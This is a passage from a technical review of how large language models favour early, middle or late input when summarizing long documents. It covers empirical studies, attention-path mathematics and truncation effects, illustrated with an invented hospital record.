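A summary can draw on every part of a document and still be worse when the important content comes late. Ravaut and colleagues located the important content by matching each human summary to sentences in its source, then averaged the positions of those sentences. They correlated this average with several scores for the model's summary. A correlation of −1 would mean that a summary always scores lower the later the important content appears, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. In the table, each figure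 for short or long texts is an average over five collections.

| Score for the summary | Flan-UL2, short texts | Mistral-7B, short texts | Mistral-7B, long texts | Mistral-7B, PubMed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs shared with the human summary | −0.128 | −0.078 | −0.318 | −0.279 |
| Similarity in meaning to the human summary (BERTScore) | −0.187 | −0.168 | −0.408 | −0.367 |
| Facts shared with the human summary | −0.098 | −0.126 | −0.208 | −0.283 |
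| Consistency with the source | 0.191 | 0.128 | −0.125 | −0.103 |
| Rating by GPT-3.5 | 0.000 | −0.058 | −0.342 | −0.322 |

Flan-UL2 has no long-text results because its summaries of long texts were too poor to analyze. On short texts, all of which fit in its window, its correlations for the first two scores were the strongest of the six models. Reading in both directions therefore did not prevent a preference for openings, although the effect was weak, since a correlation of −0.128 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in rank. Flan-UL2 may have learned this preference from its fine-tuning tasks, which included some of the same news and chat collections.

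Mistral's correlations on long texts are much stronger, but they do not separate the effect of position from the effect of document length. Ravaut and colleagues measured position in words from the start of the document, not as a share of its length, so important content tends to come later in longer documents. In a separate test, Mistral's summaries got worse when the researchers gave it more than about 4,000 tokens. Mistral may therefore miss late content partly because the documents are long. GPT-3.5, whose context window was twice as large, had a correlation of only −0.093 for word pairs on PubMed.

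In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) examined whether the statements that do reach a summary are accurate. They split each input into its documents, or into sections if it was a scientific paper, and matched each summary sentence with the part that best supported it. In four of six collections, including PubMed, statements about the middle parts were generally less faithful than statements about the first and last. A summary could mention the new heart failure diagnosis from the middle of the man's record but get its details wrong.

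The results depend on an automatic judge called MiniCheck. When Wan and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones, it scored 84.8 percent on PubMed but only 56.6 percent on Multi-News, a collection of related news articles. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the evidence for the U-shape is much stronger in medical articles than in news.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge the same summaries against the same source documents, changing only the order of the documents. Its agreement with human verdicts shifted by up to 7.8 points on Multi-News and 5.4 on PubMed. On average, agreement shifted most when the most relevant document was in the middle. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a summary against each document separately. A judge that reads a whole hospital record at once might overlook the radiologist's report and mark a correct statement about the nodule as unsupported.

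The order in which two summaries appear can also affect which one a language model judges to be better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), each judge compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. GPT-OSS-120b changed its choice in 24 percent of the pairs when the order was swapped, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53 percent.

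### Moving whole documents

In natural documents, the position of a passage is correlated with its content. Shuffling the sentences would break that correlation but make the text incoherent, so several groups have reordered whole documents instead.

Ravaut and colleagues placed one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labeled each as relevant or irrelevant, and told the models to summarize only the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when that document was neither first nor last. Flan-UL2 did best with it at the end, Mistral with it at the beginning, and GPT-3.5 with it in either place. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's summaries were less informative but just as coherent, so a reader would have had no sign that information was missing. Because the labels identified the relevant document, this test is closer to the planted-fact tests than to ordinary summarizing.

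Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize several documents with the most important one placed first, in the middle or last. On Multi-XScience, a collection of scientific abstracts, faithfulness was 62.1 percent with the important one in the middle, compared with 67.6 at the beginning and 68.2 at the end. On PubMed's medical articles, faithfulness was highest, at 93.4 percent, with the most important section in the middle. But when the sections were in their original order, statements about the middle of an article were less faithful, probably because the sections usually found there are harder to summarize accurately.

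The effect was largest in the longest inputs, sets of 100 documents totaling about 88,000 words. Faithfulness was 84.6 percent when the most important documents came at the end and 62.7 percent when they came at the beginning. The man's record, at about 36,000 words, is less than half as long as these inputs.

Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated articles or chats, had each model summarize the pair, then swapped the order of the two and repeated the test. They counted how many source sentences the summary drew from the first document in each order. The table gives the averages over 500 pairs.

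| Model and collection | Document placed first | Same document placed second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 4.03 | 4.77 |
| Mistral-7B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.58 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CNN/DailyMail | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| GPT-3.5, SAMSum | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SAMSum | 3.41 | 2.58 |

In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, the summaries significantly favored the document in second place, and in two, both with Llama, they favored the one in first place. Rahimi and colleagues call the effects modest, and each is smaller than one sentence. They are less modest in relative terms, since moving a document to second place gave it 18 percent more sentences in Mistral's summaries of news and 24 percent fewer in Llama's summaries of chats.

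Order had less influence on which sentences the models used within each document. The average position of the chosen sentences did not change significantly in 27 of 30 comparisons, which is good evidence that the models were responding to content. But the models were told that there were two unrelated articles and asked for the key point of each, so some coverage of both was almost certain. A hospital record contains no comparable instruction to give the radiologist's report its own sentence.

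### Whether the answers simply stop early

To measure the "lost in the later" pattern, Tao and colleagues split the list of facts they gave the models into quarters and calculated recall for each:

Recall from a quarter = answer sentences that the quarter supports ÷ sentences in the quarter

If a quarter of the document has 12 facts and supports 9 sentences of the answer, its recall is 75 percent. Because the formula counts answer sentences, it counts a point twice if the model repeats it.

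The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two reasoning models, and the questions were in English, Spanish and Danish. The decline from the first quarter to the last appeared across models and languages. It was steeper for longer lists, and steeper in Danish than in English.

The shuffling test, which covered 450 questions, is the clearest evidence in these studies that models can favor early content regardless of its importance. The facts came from Wikipedia articles, which tend to open with the essentials, so in the original order the models might have favored early facts because they mattered most. Shuffling made an important fact equally likely to appear anywhere, yet the distribution barely changed.

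A model that leaves late facts out of its summary may still have taken them in. It might work through the list of facts in order and stop once its answer seems long enough. Whichever facts came last would then be missing, even if the list were shuffled.

An earlier experiment gives this idea some support. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024) found that answers largely followed the order of the list of facts the models were given, with facts from each quarter of the list mostly appearing in the same quarter of the answer. None of the nine models ever used the whole list. GPT-4o drew about equally on all parts of lists with fewer than ten facts, and favored the first quarter only as the lists grew. If each answer stopped at a different point in the list, the average over many answers would show a smooth decline in use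 from the start of the list to the end.

Other results suggest early stopping is not the whole explanation. In the 2025 study, statements that the list did not support became more common toward the end of the answers. The models evidently had room for more of the supplied facts but added unsupported statements instead, although some of these may have been closing remarks. The output limit probably wasn't the cause either, because the average answers from GPT-4o and the larger Llama model were well below it.

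Recall also became more even when the researchers told the models to draw on every part of the list, so the models could use at least some of the late facts they had been leaving out. This suggests that the models had more trouble selecting facts than reading them. A more direct test would require answers of a fixed length or ask the model to start from the end of the list. If a model summarized a hospital stay in date order on one page and stopped early, it would leave out the last days, including the scan that found the nodule.

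### Conversations

A conversation has no opening paragraph that sums up the rest, so a preference for its beginning is harder to justify. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models and GPT-4o on 2,773 conversations, from short social media exchanges to public meetings of about 10,000 words. To find what the summaries had skipped, a program compared numerical representations of the sentences, marked the source sentences with the weakest matches in the summary, and calculated whether these came mostly from the beginning or the end.

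In short English conversations averaging 667 tokens, GPT-4o's summaries favored the beginning 61 percent of the time and the end 29 percent. The open models also favored the beginning, but less strongly. In French calls to a public transport company, most models slightly favored the end. The researchers think this is because callers' problems usually get resolved there. Doctor's visits also tend to end with the plan, so these calls may be the closest comparison to a clinical conversation.

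The lean nearly disappeared in conversations of 10,000 tokens or more. Sun and colleagues warn that this may not be an improvement, because a summary that covers little of a long conversation can look balanced. In their control tests, the method classified 35 percent of "summaries" built entirely from the first 15 percent of a long conversation as favoring the end. Summaries built only from the middle were divided about evenly between the two labels. A balanced result therefore cannot rule out the lost-in-the-middle pattern, since a summary drawn equally from both ends could look the same as one drawn from the center. The typical clinic transcript, at about 2,600 words, falls between the short conversations and the medium ones.

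### Bias or document structure

Rahimi and colleagues argue that most of the reported bias is a sensible response to where important content appears in documents. The argument is strong for news. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which a summarizer given only the position of each sentence scored 40.08 for word overlap with human summaries. The full system, which was also given the text of the sentences, scored 41.31.

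Document type clearly explains some of the differences between studies. Rahimi and colleagues compared scientific papers, which averaged about 9,000 tokens, with government reports, which averaged about 11,000. GPT-3.5's choice of content was nearly indistinguishable from people's in the reports but differed significantly in the papers, so length alone cannot be the reason. In the papers, Mistral took 38 percent of its content from the opening section, compared with 27 percent for the human summaries. Rahimi and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the papers to too little use of the middle. This counts against their description of the models as adapting to each type of document, because a model that had adapted well to scientific papers would match the human summaries there too.

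Their case against the lost-in-the-middle pattern is weaker. They conclude that models use the middle because, in sets of related news articles, the median depth of the content used was close to 0.45 for most models. But a perfectly U-shaped distribution would have a median of 0.5, so a median near the middle does not rule out the pattern. The distributions for GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, did not differ significantly from the human one, which is better evidence.

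Other disagreements between studies come from the models they tested. On those news sets, Mistral's median depth was 0.38, against 0.54 for the human summaries, while the other four models were within 0.03 of the human summaries. Larger models do not always match human summaries more closely, since Phi-3 came closer than GPT-3.5 did on scientific papers. Studies also used different versions of Mistral-7B. Ravaut and colleagues tested one with a window of 8,000 tokens, too small for an average government report, while Rahimi and colleagues used one with a window of 32,000.

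Different measures can give different results for the same summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set in all six possible orders. Measured by BERTScore, the summaries were significantly closer to whichever article came first, and there was no difference between the second and third. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual consistency, showed no significant effect in the same 240 summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) likewise reports that changing the order of news articles typically changed a word-overlap score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an overall score can stay the same while content from one article replaces content from another.

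None of these collections is much like a hospital record. In Adams's data, the terms that doctors put in their summaries were scattered through the whole stay, so favoring the opening, which works well for news, would work badly there. Comparing models with people is also less reassuring in medicine, because doctors' own summaries often lack test results. A model could draw on the same positions in the record as a doctor and still leave out the nodule. The summarizing models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

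## What the mathematics of attention predicts

The experiments so far used trained models, so they cannot separate the effects of training from those of the model's design. Several researchers have analyzed the design mathematically. They calculate each input token's influence, meaning how much a slight change to that token would change the numbers representing the final token, which a decoder-only model uses to predict the next word. In the simplest version of the theory, influence falls from the first token to the second-to-last and then jumps at the last. Apart from that jump, the curve resembles the "lost in the later" pattern more than a U.

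### Counting paths through the causal mask

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyzes a decoder-only model before any training. Its weights are random, so comparison scores between tokens are close to zero, and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens the causal mask allows, which are itself and those before it. The first token can attend only to itself, the second gives about half its attention to the first and half to itself, and the third gives about a third to each of the first three.

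With one such layer, the final token draws equally on every token in the input. A second layer changes this, because the final token now averages tokens that are themselves averages. In an input of four tokens, the first token contributes to all four averages, while the fourth contributes only to its own. The table gives each token's percentage share of the influence on the fourth token, for a model with attention and no residual connections.

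| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Each added layer gives early tokens more new routes to the output than it gives late ones. For long inputs, Chowdhury derives a formula for the influence at depth x after H layers:

Influence density = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)!

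If all positions had equal influence, each would have a density of 1. With two layers, the formula reduces to ln(1/x), where x is the depth. In the invented hospital record, this gives a density of 3.0 for the penicillin allergy at depth 0.05, 0.69 for the heart failure diagnosis at 0.5, and 0.22 for the lung nodule at 0.8.

### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a causal model without residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text contains and even if attention is uneven. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds. The softmax function, which turns comparisons into attention weights, never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes at least a little of each later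 token's share to the first token. The first token can draw only on itself, so none of that share returns to later tokens.

The theorem also limits how much influence a later token can keep. After t layers, the share of the token in position j is at most C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C is a constant below 1 and every attention weight is greater than ε. For the man's record of 60,000 tokens, ε has to be less than 1/60,000. Trained models give many tokens far less than an even share of attention, which makes ε smaller still and the limit very loose. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the drift but gives little information about how far it goes in a model with a few dozen layers.

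Some models let each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Wu and colleagues proved that influence still collapses onto the first token, though more slowly. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, information from the start of the man's record would need at least 15 layers to reach the end.

The theorem may help explain attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In trained models, the first token is often a sink. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which sinks appeared where the theorem predicts the collapse. When models could attend only to recent tokens, the sink was still the first token of the whole input, not the first token in the attention window. Replacing softmax with a function that can output zero weakened the sinks, which also fits the proof.

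In the untrained model, no token gives the first token more attention than any other token it can see. The first token's advantage appears only when the layers are combined, so Chowdhury's further claim that this geometry is the true origin of attention sinks is too strong. The heavy weight that a trained model puts on the first token within a single layer needs another explanation, and a common one is that models learn to put surplus attention there. A sink at the first token also does little to help the model use the allergy information, which is about 3,000 tokens into the record.

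Wu and colleagues tested the drift by training small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. The networks were still biased toward the first position, and adding layers strengthened this bias. Accuracy differed much less between the middle and last positions. A U-shape appeared only when the researchers trained networks on data in which the answer was always first or last, so the mask alone did not produce one. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) suggests that this work could help medical AI use patient data more fairly, but a sequence of eight items is very different from a hospital record.

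### What residual connections restore

Real Transformers do not collapse this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. Residual connections explain much of it, because they let the final token keep some of its own content at every layer.

Chowdhury adds them with a mixing weight, α, which is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. The remaining 1 − α comes through the residual connection. The final token's content passes through all H layers by residual connections alone with a weight of (1 − α)^H, which forms a spike on that single token. The influence of the rest of the input is a sum over r, the number of layers at which information moves by attention:

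Density at depth x = Σ (r = 1 to H) of (H choose r) × α^r × (1 − α)^(H − r) × (ln 1/x)^(r − 1) ÷ (r − 1)!

The first three factors give the total weight of all routes that use attention exactly r times. The rest of the expression is the earlier formula for r layers, which spreads that weight over the input.

With two layers and a mixing weight of 0.5, the spike on the final token is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Routes that use attention once have a total weight of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, spread evenly over the input. Routes that use it twice have a total weight of 0.25, spread as ln(1/x), where x is depth in the input. The density is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 ln(1/x), or about 1.08 at depth 0.1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.9. Integrating the density gives the first third of the input 34 percent of the influence, the middle third 23 percent and the last third 18 percent, with the other 25 percent on the final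 token.

Late positions therefore have the least influence, apart from the final token. The formula's lowest point is just before the end of the input, although Chowdhury describes the weak region as the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues confirm the late low point in their own analysis of the even-attention model, where influence declines along the input and rises only at the final token.

The spike at the final token does not help the model include the nodule in its summary. The final token of a summarization prompt is often part of the instruction, such as the last word of a request to summarize the record. If the instruction comes first, the final token may belong to the record, but only until the model writes the first word of its summary. After that, the final token is always the newest word of the summary.

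The size of the disadvantage depends on the number of layers and the mixing weight. The table applies the formula to the man's three facts. The column for the final token gives that token's share of all influence, and the other columns give densities.

| Layers and mixing weight | Final token | Allergy (0.05) | Heart failure (0.5) | Nodule (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
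| 24 layers, 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.84 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 24 layers, 0.5 | 0.00000006 | 0.090 | 0.00012 | 0.00001 |

With 24 layers and a weight of 0.5, more than 99 percent of the influence falls on text before the allergy. Residual connections with a fixed mixing weight therefore delay the collapse but do not prevent it. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved a more general rule, in which the mixing weight can differ from layer to layer. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the weights stays below a fixed limit as layers are added, but all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without limit.

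### Checks on untrained and trained models

Chowdhury checked the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model with about half a billion parameters, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the prediction, so the two ranked the positions in almost exactly the same order. In untrained versions of GPT-2 with 12 and 24 layers, influence across positions had the same general shape. This is strong evidence for the formula, but only for untrained models.

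In the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, positions at both ends of the input also had high influence, averaged over 200 inputs. The strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times afterward. Training also widened the rise at the end from one token to the last 10 to 15 percent of the input. At a depth of 0.8, the nodule would fall just outside that region.

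The trained model also had sharp peaks wherever one document ended and another began. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts without separators, and the peaks lined up with the joins. Each excerpt had its own small U-shaped curve. A hospital record consists of many notes, so if the same thing happens there, it may matter whether the nodule is in the first line of the radiologist's report or halfway through it.

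Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the theory's predictions with measurements from ten trained models, which had between 3 billion and 176 billion parameters. Chowdhury cites rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 from this work. The current version of the Herasimchyk paper uses a stricter measure, the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. A distance of 0.1 means a tenth of the input's length.

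The average distance between the collapse theory's predicted curves and the measured ones was 0.62, and setting the mixing weight to one half in every layer only reduced this to 0.60. When the researchers estimated each layer's mixing weight from the trained model, the distance fell to 0.09. The predicted curves were then broad and often U-shaped, like the measured ones, and no longer collapsed onto the first token. These inputs had 256 tokens, but with 2,048 tokens the distances were still between 0.04 and 0.16.

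The researchers had measured influence from gradients, which estimate the effect of very small changes. When they repeated the comparison by blanking out one token at a time, the average distance was 0.10. They also predicted that making every layer's attention output 20 percent weaker would shift influence from the beginning of the input toward the end, and that making it 20 percent stronger would do the reverse. They tested this in six of the models, and all 24 measurements moved in the predicted direction, although four of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. This is better evidence than a matching curve, because the researchers made the predictions without measuring influence in the altered models.

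The theory depends partly on training, because it takes its mixing weights from trained models. For models with rotary encoding, it also takes the average pattern of attention from them. The mask and residual connections do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues constructed a three-token example that meets their assumptions about attention but has 84 percent of the influence on the middle token. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion with different mathematics. They show that the mask can strengthen early positions and that residual connections can preserve an existing preference for the end, but that a U-shape requires further conditions on the model and the task.

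### The disputed role of rotary encoding

Rotary encoding rotates each token's numbers according to its position. The untrained Qwen2 model had almost the same influence curve with this encoding as without it. Engineers often blame position bias on the encoding, and many attempted fixes adjust the rotation, but Chowdhury argues from this result that such fixes treat only a symptom.

Before training, the vectors that attention compares point in random directions, and rotary encoding rotates them into other random directions. Training makes those directions meaningful, so this argument doesn't apply to a trained model. The experiment shows that the initial bias doesn't require rotary encoding, but not how much rotary encoding contributes later.

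Wu and colleagues began with a simpler encoding that lowers the attention weight by a constant factor for every token of distance. Within one layer this gives nearby tokens more weight, but the number of routes through the mask still grows with distance. The two effects balance about t ÷ (e^m − 1) tokens before the current one, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the distance penalty. With 24 layers and the strength of 0.8 that they used in their experiments, the most influential token would be about 20 tokens back. Adding layers moves the most influential position toward the beginning of the input, and a stronger penalty moves it toward the end.

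They derived a similar but much weaker effect for rotary encoding, assuming that models rely mainly on the numbers that rotate most slowly. The proof requires the total rotation across the input to stay within half a turn. The typical angle they give, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, allows roughly 31,000 tokens, or half of the man's record. Models with slower rotation could meet this condition on longer inputs. In the experiments with eight items, both encodings weakened the preference for the beginning, but rotary encoding weakened it less.

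Without the assumption about slow rotation, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that rotary encoding can give two tokens with identical content different attention weights because of their distance. This preference depends partly on the content that attention is comparing, and does not have to be for early or recent tokens. It is therefore unsafe to claim that rotary encoding generally makes models forget early text, or late text.

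### Recency from layer to layer

Measurements inside trained models seem at first to contradict the mathematics. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted occupied each of the ten positions in turn. At each layer, they estimated how much each position contributed to predicting the next word.

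The bias toward recent words grew steadily from layer to layer. In the early layers, the last two positions had 30 to 40 percent of the total importance, compared with the 20 percent they would have had if it were spread evenly. In the final layer, nearly all of it was on the last word. The importance of the first two positions peaked in the early layers, exceeding 25 percent in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, and then declined. The curves barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words, so they did not come from the meaning of the text.

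Recency grows with depth, even though depth also strengthens the pull toward the beginning, largely because of what the researchers measured. They estimated the importance of the numbers held at each position in a given layer, and by that layer the numbers no longer represent only the original word. The last position has already collected information from earlier words. At the top of the model, it must have nearly all the importance, because the model predicts the next word from that position alone.

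The path argument predicts this trend. Early positions can gain extra routes to the output in each remaining layer, so their advantage shrinks toward the top, where few layers remain. High importance at the last position in layer 20 is therefore consistent with information about the allergy having reached that position by layer 10.

Some of the recency seems to come from parts of the design that the simplest theory omits. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) addresses the conflict between Wu and colleagues' result and an earlier finding that complete decoder layers attend more to recent tokens. It attributes recency to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's numbers to a standard range, and reports the effect even without positional encoding. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that this result concerns attention within one layer, not influence through the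 whole model. They also predicted influence well without modeling LayerNorm separately, but their estimates came from models that contain it, so some of its effect may already be in the mixing weights.

The ten-word windows are a serious limitation for medical use. With 50 words, the middle positions became noticeably weaker, closer to the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but many single notes are longer than 50 words. Words such as "the" and "of" had a stronger recency bias, while nouns, verbs and other content words mattered more at the beginning of the window. Most clinical facts depend on content words, so an average over all words may overstate how much recency helps them.

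### From influence to accuracy

A token's average influence measures how much the output would change if the token changed, not how likely the model is to use the token correctly. The change can make the output worse. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and retrieval accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury also says that the measurements do not directly show accuracy.

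The initial bias does not set a firm limit on what a trained model can find, since GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect retrieval score on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recent models have therefore made Chowdhury's description of exact retrieval from the middle as "structurally hostile" under ordinary training outdated.

Training can overcome the bias because attention does not stay even. In the untrained model, a token at the end of the man's record gives the nodule about 1/60,000 of its attention. If a trained model gives the word "nodule" half of the attention in one such step, its share is 30,000 times larger. That one step could outweigh the difference in influence between the allergy and the nodule, which is about twofold in the two-layer example and about 9,000-fold with 24 layers and a mixing weight of 0.5.

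Chowdhury suggests that such steps are hard to learn for weak positions, because the training signal travels back through the same routes and shrinks by the same factor. Over 100 training steps, the weak region stayed weak, and the gap between it and the end of the input grew. But 100 steps is very little training. A Transformer also uses the same attention weights at every position, so what it learns from a fact near the beginning can help it find a similar fact elsewhere.

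The initial bias may matter more for summaries than for questions, because a request to summarize the record does not single out any passage. A general preference for some positions could then have more influence on what the model includes. This would fit the finding that models can retrieve late facts they had left out of an answer, but it remains a conjecture because none of these mathematical papers tested summaries.

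### Models that read in both directions

The path argument depends on the causal mask, so it does not apply to the encoder of an encoder-decoder model. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the whole input, every token ends up with the same average, and no position gains extra paths, regardless of the number of layers. Residual connections add some of each token's content, but equally at every position. The decoder's mask applies only to the words of the summary, so on this reasoning the nodule would start with no disadvantage.

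Wu and colleagues derive a similar result for a hybrid design, in which tokens in an opening section attend to one another in both directions and later tokens follow the causal rule. Influence then collapses onto the opening section, and every token in it keeps some share. If that section contained the man's entire record, the nodule would keep some influence rather than losing it all to the allergy, although the theorem does not show that the shares would be equal.

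Flan-UL2's steady accuracy on inputs within its training length fits this prediction. But its accuracy curve was U-shaped on longer inputs, and its summaries of short texts were slightly worse when the important content came later. The causal mask cannot explain either result. Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggest a possible cause. Even without a mask, the networks learned a bias toward both ends of the input when they had positional encoding and the training answers were always first or last.

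## Truncation, training length and training data as causes

The encoder of an encoder-decoder model has no causal mask, but the model can still lose the nodule. The software may truncate the input and drop the nodule, the record may be far longer than the texts the model was trained on, or training on those texts may have rewarded the model for relying on their openings. All three causes can also affect decoder-only models.

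### Where the cut falls

After truncation, a model with a limit of 1,024 tokens receives 1.7 percent of the man's 60,000-token record, and one with a limit of 16,384 receives 27 percent. Which facts survive depends on which part the software keeps.

| Limit and part kept | Allergy (token 3,000) | Heart failure (30,000) | Nodule (48,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens, from the start or the end | lost | lost | lost |
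| 16,384, from the start | kept | lost | lost |
| 16,384, from the end | lost | lost | kept |
| 16,384, half from each end | kept | lost | lost |

Taking half from each end drops the nodule, which is 12,000 tokens from the end. To include the nodule, a system needs a limit of about 48,000 tokens if it keeps the start, 24,000 if it splits the limit evenly, and 12,000 if it keeps the end. Every row loses the heart failure diagnosis, although later notes in a real record would probably repeat it.

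These limits are typical of encoder-decoder summarizers. BART accepts 1,024 tokens, and users have to cut anything longer, according to *Efficient Memory-Enhanced Transformer for Long-Document Summarization in Low-Resource Regimes*. Google's PEGASUS comes in versions that accept 512 or 1,024 tokens, and Google trained LongT5 on inputs of 4,096. The Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED) accepts about 16,000. The limit used in practice can be much lower than the design allows. *Is In-hospital Meta-information Useful for Abstractive Discharge Summary Generation?* (2023) used a Longformer on Japanese hospital notes with inputs of only 1,024 tokens. Adams used a Longformer encoder with a 16,384-token limit to choose the medical terms that a summary should cover. That is enough for the average stay in the Columbia records, but a stay one standard deviation longer would be twice the limit.

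*On Preserving the Knowledge of Long Clinical Texts* (2023) lists three common ways to truncate long text: keep the start, keep the end, or select the most important tokens. None of these helps much when the limit is very small. The breast cancer patients in *Multimodal BEHRT* averaged 34 reports and more than 5,000 words each, and a 512-token encoder can read at most about a tenth of that.

The best part to keep when truncating depends on the document. In *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer (2021) predicted the 50 most common diagnosis codes from finished discharge summaries, which averaged 2,740 tokens. They fine-tuned separate copies of a medical encoder on the first 512 tokens, the last 512, or 256 from each end. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the first 512 tokens beat the last 512 by more than 3 points. Combining the two raised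 the score from 82.4 to 83.7, so the end probably held some information that the start lacked, although the combined model was also larger. Each copy read a short text of the same length, so the gap reflects the content of the two parts rather than a position effect. A record in date order is laid out differently, so keeping the end might work better there.

Users may not notice that the software has cut anything. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya reads at most the first 512 tokens and drops the rest without a warning. When the deciding passage was in the dropped part, Laya answered 26.4 percent of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had read the passage. The software does set a flag when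 it drops text, but it does so even when Laya has read the deciding passage.

### Missing sections at the end of the note

Losses that look like the result of truncation can have other causes. In *ACI-BENCH*, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BART and LED to write clinic notes from transcripts of role-played visits. The transcripts averaged about 1,300 tokens, slightly over BART's limit but far below LED's. For each model, they compared writing the whole note at once with having a separately trained copy write each section. The table shows similarity to a reference note, averaged over several measures and scored out of 100.

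| Section, in order | BART, whole note | BART, by section | LED, whole note | LED, by section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 48.0 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Physical exam | 12.9 | 48.2 | 3.7 | 26.3 |
| Test results | 1.4 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 19.1 |
| Assessment and plan | 7.3 | 42.7 | 7.3 | 30.3 |

When the models wrote whole notes, the later sections were almost entirely missing. Input truncation cannot be the main reason, because LED could read every transcript in full and BART recovered the sections with the same input limit. The loss occurred late in the output rather than the input. The identical scores for the plan suggest that the scoring program found no plan in either model's notes.

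Yim and colleagues think the notes were longer than the summaries these models usually write. They also point out that some training notes lacked sections, and that the program identified sections by their headings, so it would have counted a plan without a heading as missing. The models had only 67 visits to learn from. GPT-4, which wrote whole notes without fine-tuning, scored 45.4 on the plan.

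### Positions that training rarely covered

A model can process the whole record and still use parts of it badly because its training included few texts that long. BERT and BART learn a separate set of numbers for each position, and training adjusts the numbers for position 900 only when a text is at least 900 tokens long. According to *Efficient Memory-Enhanced Transformer for Long-Document Summarization in Low-Resource Regimes*, most models were initially trained on sequences of just 512 tokens. Relative and rotary encodings can represent any distance, but the rest of the model was not trained on the values that very long distances produce. Flan-UL2, for example, had steady accuracy wherever the relevant information appeared in inputs up to its training length, but in longer inputs it was less accurate when the information was in the middle than when it was near the start or end.

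The type of position encoding should affect which of the man's facts the model is more likely to lose. If each position has its own numbers, the model has had the least training on the last positions, so the nodule is at greater risk than the allergy. With rotary encoding, the distance between tokens matters instead. A decoder-only model writes its summary after the record, so the allergy is farthest from the summary and would be at greater risk than the nodule, which is closest. This would fit the finding by Veseli and colleagues that facts at the start lost their advantage as inputs approached the window limit.

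The measured losses in encoders can be small. *Technical Report* (2023) tested how well models label names in text. BERT's score fell from 90.7 to 88.4 for later positions in longer sequences, and the score of a version with rotary encoding fell from 85.3 to 81.3.

Khan and T separated the effects of training length and truncation by fine-tuning two copies of Laya, one on short texts only and the other also on texts of up to about 1,200 tokens. The second copy was 27.6 points more accurate when the deciding passage was inside the window, but no more accurate when the software had cut the passage. Training on longer texts also made a larger window more useful. Increasing the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the original model and 21.6 points for the copy trained on long texts.

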